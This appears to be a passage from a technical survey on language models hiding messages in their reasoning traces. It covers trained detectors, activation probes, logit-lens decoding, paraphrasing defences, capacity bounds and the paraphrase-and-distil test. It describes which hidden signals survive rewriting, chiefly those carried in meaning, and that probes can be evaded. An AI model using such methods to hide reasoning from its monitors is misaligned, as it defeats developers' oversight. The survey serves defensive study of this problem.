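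The square root law assumes that a sender disturbs a cover distribution that exists independently of the sender. It does not limit a model whose own usual output defines that distribution, though it would apply to a model that imperfectly imitated another.

The entropy ceiling needs no reference, but for a fixed prompt it limits only messages chosen independently of that prompt. At temperature zero the ceiling is 0 bits, yet the model could still reveal the 12-bit line number, because the flaw and the trace both change with the program.

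If one-way functions exist, the cryptographic proofs show that no efficient detector that reads only text can catch every possible code. The identity-testing bounds also apply to auditors who have only samples. Neither result covers a developer who can compute the model's probabilities and run it on chosen prompts. The classical theorems don't guarantee that such a developer would find a code either, because they were not proved for auditors with a working copy of the sender.

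## What trained classifiers and model judges catch

An auditor who cannot calculate likelihood ratios can instead train a detector on texts labeled as innocent or as carrying a message. The detector's score depends heavily on where those texts came from.

### How to build a detector

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a function f that scores each text x, plus a threshold τ. The detector flags the text if f(x) ≥ τ. To train one, researchers collect innocent texts, make stego texts with known hiding schemes, and adjust f until the stego texts tend to score higher. They then test the detector on labelled texts they held back.

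Early detectors used hand-picked features, such as how often certain synonyms appeared. Later ones used neural networks that learn their own features, and many now start from BERT, a 2018 language model. Yan and colleagues list 60 neural detectors published since 2019, only five of which can use today's large language models.

Lowering τ catches more messages but also causes more false alarms. Plotting power against false-alarm rate for every value of τ gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing produces a diagonal line, where the two rates are equal. No detector's curve can rise above the likelihood-ratio test's curve.

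### Scores on short texts

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, fine-tuned two open models of about seven billion parameters, Llama and Bloomz, to classify sentences as steganographic or innocent. They took 10,000 innocent sentences each from film reviews, news and Twitter. To make the steganographic sentences, they trained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on each source and hid messages in the output with three schemes.

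When the training and test sentences came from the same source and scheme, Llama was right 88% to 91% of the time on film reviews and news, and 78% to 82% on tweets. On film reviews with a scheme called arithmetic coding, Llama's accuracy was 89%, compared with 74% for the best earlier detector. Accuracy rose with sentence length, from below 80% for sentences of fewer than 10 tokens to at least 90% above 20 tokens and 100% above 70.

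Detection was less accurate when the text came from a stronger model and carried fewer hidden bits. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned Llama as a detector in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*. Its accuracy was 92% to 99% on an older scheme that hides 5 bits per word, but fell to 69% to 84% on a scheme that uses a large language model and hides 1 or 2 bits per word.

Those two schemes differ in more than their hiding rate, so the rate may not explain the whole gap. Tang and colleagues tried both rates within the newer scheme, at three settings of another parameter. Messages hidden at 2 bits per word were easier to detect than those at 1 bit, by 10 points or more, at two settings and slightly harder at the third. A detector given a mixture of rates was right only 67% to 68% of the time.

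A sender could use a far lower rate in a long reasoning trace. The earlier example of 205 bits in a 10,000-token trace comes to about 0.02 bits per token, roughly a fiftieth of the lowest rate in these tests.

For comparison, Tang and colleagues ran a weaker detector from 2019 on the same texts. It scored 51% to 60% on the newer scheme. Anyone who had tested the scheme only against that detector might have concluded that it was nearly undetectable.

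### Detecting the message or the model

In most of these studies, people wrote the innocent texts and a language model wrote the stego texts. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers usually take sentences from a dataset as the innocent texts, then give a model the opening words of those sentences and have it continue them with a hidden message. A detector can therefore score well by recognising machine-written text, whether or not the text contains a message.

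One of Bai and colleagues' results suggests that this happens. Their detector flagged 76% of texts made with Discop, a scheme that leaves the language model's probabilities unchanged, and only 5% of human-written texts. Because Discop texts have the same distribution as the model's ordinary output, the detector should also flag about 76% of texts that the same model writes with no message in them. Bai and colleagues attribute their detectors' success to judging how fluent and sensible a text is, and the texts the detectors misclassified were mostly short and very fluent.

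*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) notes that finding a hidden message may require telling apart encoded and unmodified outputs from the same model. An auditor of reasoning traces always faces this harder task, because a model writes the innocent traces too. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, researchers fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to detect a scheme that preserves the generating model's probabilities. Both classifiers were right about 50% of the time on texts from three language models, no better than guessing. Three human readers, given 250 encoded and 250 unmodified texts, also struggled to tell them apart.

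### When the test differs from the training

A detector learns the difference between one set of innocent texts and one set of stego texts, and that difference may not hold for texts from other sources. Researchers who study images call this cover-source mismatch. *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets* (2017) explains that innocent images from a different source have different feature values, so a rule that separated innocent from stego images in training separates them less well.

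Bai and colleagues measured the effect on text by training one general detector and testing it on material it had not seen. They trained it on film reviews with arithmetic coding and tweets with Huffman coding, which gives more likely words shorter strings of message bits. The table gives results per 1,000 texts of each kind. The last column is calculated from those results, assuming that one text in a thousand carries a message.

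| Test texts | New to the detector | Messages caught per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Accuracy | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, arithmetic coding | Nothing | 935 | 53 | 94% | 1.7% |
| Film reviews, Discop | Scheme | 761 | 53 | 85% | 1.4% |
| Tweets, Huffman coding | Nothing | 818 | 217 | 80% | 0.4% |
| News, arithmetic coding | Topic | 744 | 124 | 81% | 0.6% |
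| Commonsense dataset, arithmetic coding | Topic | 710 | 225 | 74% | 0.3% |
| Second set of film reviews, arithmetic coding | Dataset only | 920 | 33 | 94% | 2.7% |

With the same scheme, the detector trained on film reviews raised more than twice as many false alarms on news and caught about a fifth fewer hidden messages. It did no worse on a second set of film reviews, so the loss depends on how much the new texts differ from the training texts. The detector also raised many false alarms on tweets after training on tweets, probably because they are short, so mismatch doesn't explain every error.

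An auditor of reasoning traces should expect the traces to differ from the classifier's training data in both topic and hiding scheme, since a code that a model developed on its own would not appear in any training set. *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets* describes remedies from image steganalysis, such as training on a mixture of sources or picking the closest source for each image. These remedies still need innocent examples that resemble the suspected material, so the circular problem of finding a clean reference remains.

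### Why average accuracy says little

The general detector was right 94% of the time on familiar film reviews, but if one text in a thousand carried a message, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. In 100,000 texts, it would catch about 94 of the 100 with messages and wrongly flag about 5,300 others. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this because researchers test with equal numbers of innocent and stego texts. Yan and colleagues note that accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are correct) and similar measures suit cases where the two kinds are about equally common.

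A developer who reads millions of traces would have to raise the threshold until false alarms were rare, and a detector's average accuracy does not show what share of stego texts it would still catch. For example, two detectors could each be right 90% of the time on balanced tests. If the first produces bell-curve scores with equal spread for stego and ordinary texts, it catches about 30% of stego texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the second detects an unmistakable sign that appears in 80% of stego texts and never in ordinary ones, it catches 80% with no false alarms.

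*STEGOGUARD-LM* therefore recommends publishing the false-alarm rate on clean text at the chosen threshold alongside any overall score. Measuring a very low rate takes a large test set. Each row of the table uses 1,000 clean texts, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about one alarm among them, too few for a reliable estimate.

### Asking a language model to judge

A simpler approach is to ask a language model, without fine-tuning it, whether a text looks steganographic, suspicious or illegible. When Bai and colleagues tried this with Llama, it flagged 96% of the tweets with hidden messages and 96% of those without them. After they fine-tuned the same model on labelled examples, it was right 79% of the time.

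Showing a judge examples helped only partly. Given 32 labelled examples, an early version of ChatGPT caught 93% of the messages hidden in film reviews with arithmetic coding, but it also flagged about 60% of the reviews with no message. On news with messages hidden by Huffman coding, it missed nearly half the messages and flagged a third of the texts without one. Today's much more capable models might well do better on GPT-2's clumsier sentences. But if a scheme leaves the text's distribution unchanged, no judge that reads only the text can do better than chance.

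The wording of a prompt can matter even after training. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Bloomz on tweets with eight different prompts. The model was right 75% of the time with a prompt that asked for "yes" or "no", but it classified every tweet as innocent with a prompt that contained no question and required a 0 or a 1.

Anwar and colleagues argue that judging text by how odd it looks can miss hidden content that looks normal and flag strange text that is a harmless by-product of training. A judge would probably flag the repeated "illusions" in o3's traces, even if they are accidental. A sender who hides a message by choosing between "firm" and "robust" at their usual frequencies leaves nothing odd for the judge to detect. Anwar and colleagues also point out that such a judge relies on a notion of normal text. That notion comes from the judge's own training, so it may not fit the suspected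 model.

A legibility judge is still useful for detecting illegible reasoning, because the illegibility is visible in the text. It can flag that a trace has become unreadable, but someone then has to work out what the trace means.

### Looking for a known secret inside the model

In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied models fine-tuned to leak a short secret from the prompt through ordinary-looking replies. They showed that the leak could leave the usual text statistics within the range that harmless fine-tuning produces, so a shift in those statistics is poor evidence of a hidden message. A developer with the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes and generates text.

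They therefore trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the secret from the activations. In the later layers, the probes recovered the secret up to 33% more accurately from the leaking models than from the original ones. The probes can detect the secret because a model has to keep it available internally while it writes.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, tested this idea on five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each trained to hide 32 bits in a 32-token reply. For each layer they measured how closely a probe's prediction matched the secret, and they flagged a model only if the match was unusually close at every layer they tracked. They set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. A linear probe and a small neural network each flagged four of the five models, and they missed different ones, so together they caught all five. They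 also found that models trained to evade such probes can do so, although a more tightly controlled set of test prompts restored detection.

Using both probes could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 10%. The 5% figure also comes from repeated tests on the original models, so it may not hold for a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. More fundamentally, the auditor has to know the secret to train the probe, so the probe is better suited to a password in the prompt than to a plan the model devised while reasoning.

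### Decoding a simple cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried to recover a whole reasoning trace without using knowledge of how it was encoded. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, on 85,500 examples to reason in ROT-13 while answering in English. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "state" becomes "fgngr".

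The model was then given 50 questions about state capitals. In one, it had to name the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born, which required identifying Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% correctly, and the right person and state usually appeared in its decoded traces.

Fang and Marks used the logit lens to read the traces. A model normally converts the activations of its last layer into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer. While the model was writing a ROT-13 word, the most likely token in its later middle layers was often the English word. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. They kept only the tokens to which the lens assigned a high probability, removed repeated words and gave the fragments to a small Llama model, which rewrote them as a readable paragraph.

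A larger Llama model compared each paragraph with the true English reasoning and scored the similarity from 0 to 10. Filtering by confidence gave clearly better scores than taking every token from layer 58, which did much better than layer 40. These scores measure overall resemblance, not the share of traces that the method decoded correctly.

A rewritten paragraph can read well and still be wrong. In one trace, the model correctly reasoned that Hillary Clinton was Secretary of State in 2009. But the lens also produced the fragment "Cond" several times, and the rewritten version first named Condoleezza Rice, serving under George W. Bush, then switched to Clinton halfway through. In another, the rewriting model gave Sally Ride's birthplace as Sacramento, where the original trace had only California. An auditor would need to check any important claim against the raw fragments.

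Fang and Marks also searched for particular ideas. They recorded the activations that the plain words "Sally Ride" produced, subtracted those for random words, and looked for similar activations in the encoded trace. The similarity peaked where the trace discussed her. An auditor could use this method to search for a named topic without knowing the code, if the model represents the topic the same way when it writes in code.

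ROT-13 makes that likely because it is a widely known cipher that changes each word's spelling but keeps the words and their order. The training traces were also translations of the model's own English reasoning, and the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters. Fang and Marks acknowledge that this may have left the model's English representations mostly intact, and that reinforcement learning could produce codes that do not map neatly onto English.

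The experiment also concerns text that is visibly encoded. If a model kept track of a lamp by writing about putting a tent in a rucksack, the logit lens might show only "tent", which is already in the text. To find the lamp, someone would still have to work out what the model used the word for.

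## Rewriting the reasoning to destroy hidden messages

A developer who cannot find or decode a hidden message can still try to destroy it. The usual way is to have a second model, called a paraphraser, reword every reasoning trace while keeping its meaning. If a message depends on whether the trace contains "firm" or "robust", a paraphraser that picks its own adjective will erase it, even if nobody suspected it was there.

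When the suspected model is writing to itself, it must continue from the rewritten text instead of the original. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, suggest rewriting at several points in a long trace. Between rewrites, the model can still use any message it has hidden since the last rewrite.

### A trace passed through a noisy channel

Let M be the hidden message, Z the original trace and Z′ the rewritten one. The paraphraser reads Z and has no other information about M. By a result called the data-processing inequality, rewriting then cannot add information about the message:

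I(M;Z′) ≤ I(M;Z).

The reason is that Z′ contains no information about M beyond what is already in Z. Anything in Z′ that does not come from Z comes from the paraphraser's random choices, which are unrelated to the message. Z may still contain information about M that Z′ lacks, which is the information the rewriting destroyed.

The surviving information also cannot exceed the capacity of the rewriting step,

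C = the largest possible value of I(Z;Z′),

where the sender may choose Z in any way at all. Suppose a sender writes "firm" for 0 and "robust" for 1, and the paraphraser swaps the two words 40% of the time. The capacity of that choice is 1 − h(0.4), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or about 0.029 bits. A single adjective then tells the receiver almost nothing. But a trace with a thousand such choices can still carry about 29 bits, because the sender can spread each bit over many positions with an error-correcting code.

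If the paraphraser swaps the words half the time, the capacity is zero and no code can get a message through. The same is true if it always writes "sound" in place of either word. A paraphraser can therefore remove a signal either by adding noise or by standardising the text.

The bound holds whether or not anyone can detect a message. It covers every code and every key, including perfectly secure schemes, which no detector can catch. The developer doesn't need a cover distribution or a detection threshold, and there are no false alarms because the paraphraser rewrites every trace. However, any mistake the paraphraser makes can damage traces that contain no hidden message.

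### What a proof has to assume about the paraphraser

The data-processing inequality alone guarantees very little, because a paraphraser that copied every trace word for word would satisfy it and leave the whole message intact. To prove that at most a certain number of bits survive rewriting, a developer needs a bound on C, which depends on how the paraphraser would treat every trace the sender might write.

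One sufficient condition is easy to state. Suppose that, with probability at least c, the paraphraser ignores its input and draws its output from one fixed distribution. Then

I(M;Z′) ≤ (1 − c) × I(M;Z),

because the message is lost completely in those cases and can at best survive whole in the others. With c = 0.99, a trace that carried 5,000 hidden bits would keep at most 50.

No useful paraphraser could meet this condition for all traces, because it must not turn a trace that concludes "the program is safe" into one that concludes the opposite. At best, the condition could hold among traces with the same meaning. A developer with the paraphraser's weights can test a pair of traces by estimating the total variation distance between their possible rewrites, as in the password comparison. But a long trace has far too many likely versions for anyone to test every pair.

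Developers also have to trust that the paraphraser cannot decode the hidden message, because one that could might reproduce it, deliberately or not. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend using a weaker model, which is unlikely to read and preserve the hidden information.

### Limited edits and unlimited rewriting

Most of the theory about rewriting comes from research on watermarks. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets someone with a key recognise text from a particular model. Someone trying to remove a watermark without the key faces much the same problem as a developer trying to remove a hidden message.

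Some hidden signals provably survive a limited amount of editing. In *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) constructed a watermark that no efficient detector can notice without the key, and that survives if an adversary inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the tokens. The watermark uses a pseudorandom error-correcting code, whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. Each token acts as an index into the codeword, which helps the signal survive when an editor adds or removes words.

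Other schemes carry longer messages under similar limits. *STEAD* (2026) proves that a receiver can recover the message if the edits stay below a stated bound. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) requires the rewritten text to stay within a set distance of the original in a numerical representation of meaning. A developer who relies on a paraphraser therefore has to know that its changes exceed such limits.

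Golowich and Moitra's theorem also has conditions that reasoning traces may barely meet. The vocabulary must grow with the desired level of security, and the average entropy per token must be at least a constant fraction of the maximum. A trace with 0.5 bits per token and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens reaches about 3% of the maximum. Golowich and Moitra show why the entropy condition is needed with a simple attack. If very few tokens have any entropy, an editor can replace all of them with one fixed token, which leaves no entropy to carry the watermark. A paraphraser that standardised the few open choices in a trace would work the same way.

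In theory, the person removing the signal has the advantage if there is no limit on the rewriting. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can remove any watermark if two assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original, and must be able to make random changes that often preserve quality and can eventually turn any good answer into any other.

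The attack is a random walk. At each step the attacker makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words, and keeps the change only if the text's quality has not fallen. After enough steps, the probability of ending at any particular text no longer depends on the starting text. The final text is then independent of the watermark's key, so a detector flags it no more often than it flags unwatermarked text. The whole walk therefore has nearly zero capacity, in the sense used above.

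Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three watermarks in text from the open model Llama 2. Before the attack, the detectors' average scores were between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above the level for ordinary text. Afterward, they were between 0.7 and 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 rated the rewritten text only slightly lower in quality.

A developer cannot apply this theorem directly to reasoning traces, because the walk preserves quality but can change the meaning. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker trying to remove the watermark from an essay only needs another essay that would get the same grade. A developer who replaced a model's reasoning with an equally good argument for the same answer would destroy any hidden message, but would no longer be reading the model's reasoning.

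The walk can also take too long. The number of steps it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − g), where g measures how slowly the starting text's influence fades, approaching 1 when it fades very slowly. Nobody can compute g for realistic texts. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, instead asked language models which of two original texts an edited text had come from. After up to 1,000 word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document, one model identified the origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest. A sender who chose between two such originals could therefore send about one bit that would survive all the edits.

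On average, the walks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, but the estimate fell to about 10% after people checked whether the edited texts were still as good as the originals. The automatic judges that guided the walks were part of the problem, since even the best one scored only 77% against human judgements. Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can connect every pair of good texts. A story much like *Star Wars* could hardly turn into one like *The Lord of the Rings* without passing through muddled versions. Two different proofs of the same theorem may be just as hard to connect.

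### Three bits per kilobyte

Roger and Greenblatt were the first to measure how much hidden information survives paraphrasing by a language model. For each of 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions, they hid a random message in a model's answer, had a paraphraser rewrite the answer, and checked whether a decoder could still recover the message.

They tried six hiding schemes. Two were watermarking methods, run on Llama 2, that they adapted to carry several bits. The other four used prompts that told GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 how to hide the message, for example in the choice of opening sentence or in invented acronyms. Because programs and prompts supplied the hiding methods, the paraphraser faced a harder test than they expected models of the time to pose unaided.

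GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answers in two ways. In the first, it received only the answer and an instruction to keep its meaning. In the second, it also saw the question and kept only the relevant parts of the answer, which helped against schemes that add irrelevant details.

To estimate the surviving information, Roger and Greenblatt measured how often the decoder recovered the entire message. If this happens with probability f for an n-bit message, their estimate is

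C = n − h(f) − (1 − f) × log₂(2ⁿ − 1).

For example, a 30-bit message that arrives intact 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits. The formula counts every other result as completely scrambled, even a message with 29 correct bits. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that this understates the true capacity, although two other ways of estimating it gave similar results.

In nearly every case, fewer than 2 bits per answer survived, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that most harmed answer quality transmitted more than 1 bit. For comparison, Llama 2's ordinary answers to the general instructions had about 600 bits of entropy per kilobyte.

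Paraphrasing had little effect on the apparent quality of the mathematical reasoning. GPT-3.5's rewrites of GPT-4's answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. But on the general instructions, the paraphrased answers did 8% worse. Rewriting GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the cost, at the prices of the time, and about 50% to the time needed to produce them.

The 3-bit figure also depends on penalising answers that look suspicious. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each independently detect an n-bit message with probability q. The message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser does not, so about n × q × (1 − q) bits survive on average. With 30 bits and a q of one half, that is 7.5 bits per answer. A penalty for suspicious answers ruled out the most blatant use of acronyms. A more careful use of acronyms, which hid a message only when a judge model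 would not flag it, still got about 2 bits through.

### What the figure leaves open

A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes. At 3 bits per kilobyte, it could still carry 120 bits, nearly enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The 12-bit line number of a flaw in a program would fit into 4 kilobytes. These figures assume that the sender can hide bits in a whole trace as efficiently as in the experiment's short answers, and can correct errors across it.

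The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte covers only six schemes against one paraphraser, so it is not an upper limit on what a better scheme might get through. Roger and Greenblatt left out schemes that exploit patterns in how a particular paraphraser rewrites text, such as a type of phrase it tends to leave unchanged. They reasoned that a developer could remove such patterns by training the paraphraser after fixing the suspected model's weights, but they did not train one themselves.

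Their schemes may have been stronger or weaker than a model's own code would be. Programs can compute complicated functions and share random seeds in advance, which a model may be unable to do. But after long reinforcement learning, a model might find regularities in language that no researcher has thought of.

Even a proven limit on the number of bits a hidden message can carry would not necessarily limit the harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, starts from the problem of stopping a program that handles confidential data from leaking it, which Butler Lampson described in 1973. Lampson suggested reducing the capacity of any channel that cannot be closed. Schroeder de Witt objects that a capable sender can use the remaining capacity to send the fact that matters most. Whether a patient has a certain diagnosis can be sent in a single bit, and leaking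 it may do more damage than leaking the rest of the record.

Under this argument, a low capacity is reassuring only if the sender is an ordinary program that wouldn't single out the most harmful fact, if the sender and receiver can't agree on which fact to send, or if the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a page of reasoning could carry the answer to a yes-or-no question but not an explanation of a complicated attack.

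### Formatting, wording and meaning

How well rewriting works depends on which feature of the text carries the signal. Anwar and colleagues distinguish signals in formatting, such as extra spaces between words, from signals in wording, such as a choice between "big" and "large". A signal can also be in the meaning, such as which facts a text mentions.

Formatting is the only part of a trace where a developer can prove that no hidden message survives. A simple program can remove extra spaces, convert look-alike characters to ordinary letters and put every trace into the same layout. Traces that differ only in these respects become identical, so those differences have zero capacity to carry a message.

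Wording needs a language model, which brings back the problem of bounding the paraphraser. Meaning is harder still. Imagine an ideal paraphraser that extracts a trace's meaning, S, discards the text and writes a new one from S alone. Everything about the message then has to pass through S, so

I(M;Z′) ≤ I(M;S) ≤ H(S).

An ideal paraphraser removes every signal in formatting and wording, but any signal in the meaning can pass through. If a trace has 5,000 bits of entropy and meaning accounts for a tenth of them, up to 500 bits of a hidden message can survive.

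Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasers on signals of each kind to find out whether developers can rely on paraphrasing, followed by retraining, to test for hidden reasoning. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to summarise loan applications and then decide from the summary alone whether to accept them. The correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, which the summary could reveal only through a hidden signal. Without the signal, the model could reach about 70% accuracy using the openly stated finances.

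The researchers tried six hidden signals, two of each kind. The milder paraphraser kept all the details and changed the text lightly. Its prompt was based on one that Anthropic's Fabien Roger wrote for mathematical reasoning. The aggressive paraphraser had instructions to disrupt every possible hidden signal while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the model's decisions were correct for each signal.

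| Where the signal sits | Original summary | Mild paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

The milder paraphraser removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive one disrupted all four signals carried by formatting and wording but left the two carried by meaning almost intact.

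The lower scores are hard to interpret. A score near 70% could come from the openly stated finances, so it does not show that any of the hidden signal survived. A score of 38% does not show that the text was clean either. If the two decisions are equally common, 38% is below chance, so the model is still responding to something in the text, and a receiver could be right 62% of the time by reversing its answers.

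The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the content. For each signal, another model compared 100 originals with their rewrites and judged that 12% to 24% of the rewrites, depending on the signal, had lost or changed important content. For the milder paraphraser, the overall figure was 3%. In one rewrite, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, and in another, 12 years became "a decade and a half".

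These errors affected decisions even without a hidden signal. Anwar and colleagues gave ordinary summaries to a model that had never seen any of the codes. After aggressive paraphrasing, its accuracy on applications it should have accepted rose from 71% to 74%, while its accuracy on those it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. Vague wording had removed some of the warning signs. A developer who paraphrased reasoning traces this heavily might lose details that a monitor needs.

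These results are consistent with the low rate that Roger and Greenblatt measured. Each loan summary carried only one hidden bit, less than the 2 bits per answer that sometimes got through in the earlier experiment. The loan experiment shows that a single bit can survive rewriting almost every time. However, the researchers had trained the signals into the model with explicit examples, and they note that a code that emerged by itself might be messier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also leave more room for choices of meaning than mathematical working does.

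### Rewriting the choices as well as the words

Two later papers study signals carried by the meaning of the text. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) tested four open models on two sets of questions and found that these signals survived standard paraphrasing better than comparable signals carried by wording. In *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that any paraphraser that preserves meaning must also preserve signals carried by what a model chooses to do.

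The most drastic defence is to forbid written reasoning. When Zhou and May told models to answer without it, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on difficult science questions and by 28 to 43 points on mathematics. Most developers would not accept that loss, and they would also have no reasoning to monitor.

A gentler option is to tell the paraphraser what kind of signal to remove. Zhou and May tried this with three models on the science questions, where each trace carried four or five hidden bits on average. With standard paraphrasing, the receiver recovered the complete message from 89% to 99% of traces. When they told the paraphraser which feature of the reasoning carried the message and instructed it to flatten that feature, the recovery rate fell to between 20% and 41%.

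Random guessing would recover a four- or five-bit message only 3% to 6% of the time, so some information still got through. The receiver misread between 27% and 37% of the bits. If errors are independent and affect zeros and ones equally, each reasoning step can carry 0.05 to 0.16 bits, compared with 0.83 to 0.98 under standard paraphrasing. A 500-step trace could then carry between 23 and 82 bits.

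The defender in this test also had the unusual advantage of knowing what to look for. Zhou and May tested the targeted paraphraser against only one kind of signal, so its success may not carry over to others. A paraphraser that targeted every feature that might carry a message would have to remove much of what makes reasoning worth reading.

Their results also depended heavily on the paraphraser. When a different model did the standard rewriting of mathematical traces, the share of complete messages that the receiver recovered rose by 29 percentage points for one source model and fell by 38 for another. A developer who had tested only one paraphraser would have learned little about the other.

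Krzyzanowski and colleagues intervene before the model chooses how its reasoning will continue. They pair a strong model that the developer does not trust with a small one. At each point where the reasoning could go in different directions, the small model writes the first few tokens of the next part and the strong model continues from there. The small model has never seen the hidden message, so the direction it picks cannot depend on the message.

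In a synthetic test on difficult mathematics problems, where the researchers knew the code, this reduced the capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision point, with task accuracy at 0.96. At that rate, a sender would need about 150 decision points to convey the 12-bit line number, up from six. The researchers report a weaker result for models they had fine-tuned to hide messages in summaries, programs and stories, where the protocol caused some errors in the hidden bits and slightly reduced task accuracy.

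If the small model picks the direction, a monitor can no longer see from the trace which direction the strong model would have picked. This method also needs a small model that can make a sensible start on the problem. Roger and Greenblatt describe a related difficulty with paraphrasers, which may recognise that an unusual example or a large prime number could carry a message but be unable to produce a good replacement. They suggest penalising a model for choices that are hard to replace, such as using an obscure example of a phenomenon instead of the standard one.

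### Paraphrasers that bring the message into the open

A paraphraser can also make a hidden message readable. The data-processing inequality allows this because it limits Shannon information but not usable information.

Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to destroy hidden messages in a model's reasoning. The suspected model had learned to track a coin's state using code words for heads and tails. Its reasoning traces helped it far more than they helped a sentinel, a similar model that had not learned the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between how much the traces help each model.

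A paraphraser can close the gap either by helping the sentinel or by making the trace useless to the suspected model. To encourage it to help the sentinel, the researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for reducing the gap and penalised it whenever its rewriting changed the suspected model's answer. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap. The sentinel could now use the traces, and the suspected model benefited from them as before. A paraphraser trained only to keep the traces useful and the answers unchanged did not have this effect.

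An exposed message is more useful to a developer than an erased one because it reveals what the model was hiding. But the training depends on tasks with known answers, a sentinel that does not know the code, and a suspected model that uses its hidden content on those tasks. The experiment also used a very simple code, with two interchangeable words for heads and two for tails.

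## Testing whether hidden content helps the model

A hidden message that matters must change what its reader can do. The model that tracked a coin in code words could name the coin's final side from its own traces, while a similar model that did not know the code mostly could not. Even when the text looks normal, developers can measure effects like this by showing a trace to different models, altering it or withholding it, and comparing the answers.

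Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prisoners' problem. The prisoners hide messages because they want to escape, and the warden can see an escape attempt even if the letters look harmless. Such a test works only if the auditor can intercept the text and replay it to more than one reader, and if the readers' responses are safe to try out, for instance on an isolated computer. The message must also affect behaviour during the test, so the auditor would miss a message that a reader stored and acted on months later.

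### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Fabien Roger of Anthropic reported one such test in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). He was looking for codes in the wording or layout of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. A model could, for example, record one bit by choosing a numbered list over a bulleted one, then use that bit later in the trace. The method, called paraphrase-and-distil, has four steps:

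1. Collect 10,000 reasoning traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a mathematics problem correctly.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase each trace.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to write like the original traces, and another copy to write like the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems and compare their accuracy.

In the last step, each copy writes its own reasoning from start to finish, without the paraphraser. If the original model relied on a code in its wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse, because the paraphraser would have removed the code from its training examples.

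A more direct test would be to paraphrase each paragraph while the original model was still reasoning. Roger tried this briefly and found that the procedure itself lowered the model's performance. Asking the model to put its reasoning into tagged blocks cut its accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

The two copies were almost equally accurate on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. They differed by about 1.4 percentage points, judging by a figure Roger gave in a discussion with readers. Written reasoning clearly helped, since accuracy was more than 50 points lower without it. A copy trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering also did poorly, so the benefit did not come just from extra computing time.

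Roger repeated the experiment with weaker base models. They did much worse overall, but again it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases. Results were slightly worse when the paraphraser worked on each trace in separate pieces, which made the style less consistent. He also deleted words at random before training one of the weaker models. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly and deleting 20% reduced it much more, but the loss was about the same for originals and paraphrases. He considers this result ambiguous, because a base model may simply learn poorly from badly damaged text.

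### How much a small difference rules out

A small difference between the copies limits the role of a code only if the paraphraser destroys a good part of it. Suppose a code in the wording adds h points to the model's accuracy, and the paraphraser removes a share r of that benefit. If the base model learns the rest of the code from the examples, the difference between the copies is r × h, so

h = difference / r.

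Roger thought that paraphrasing had broken at least 20% of any link between wording and later reasoning, because the paraphrases looked more standardised and their details varied randomly. If r is at least 0.2, h is at most five times the difference, or about 7 points. He found this reassuring compared with the 50-point benefit of written reasoning, but said that a 5-point difference in a future model would worry him greatly.

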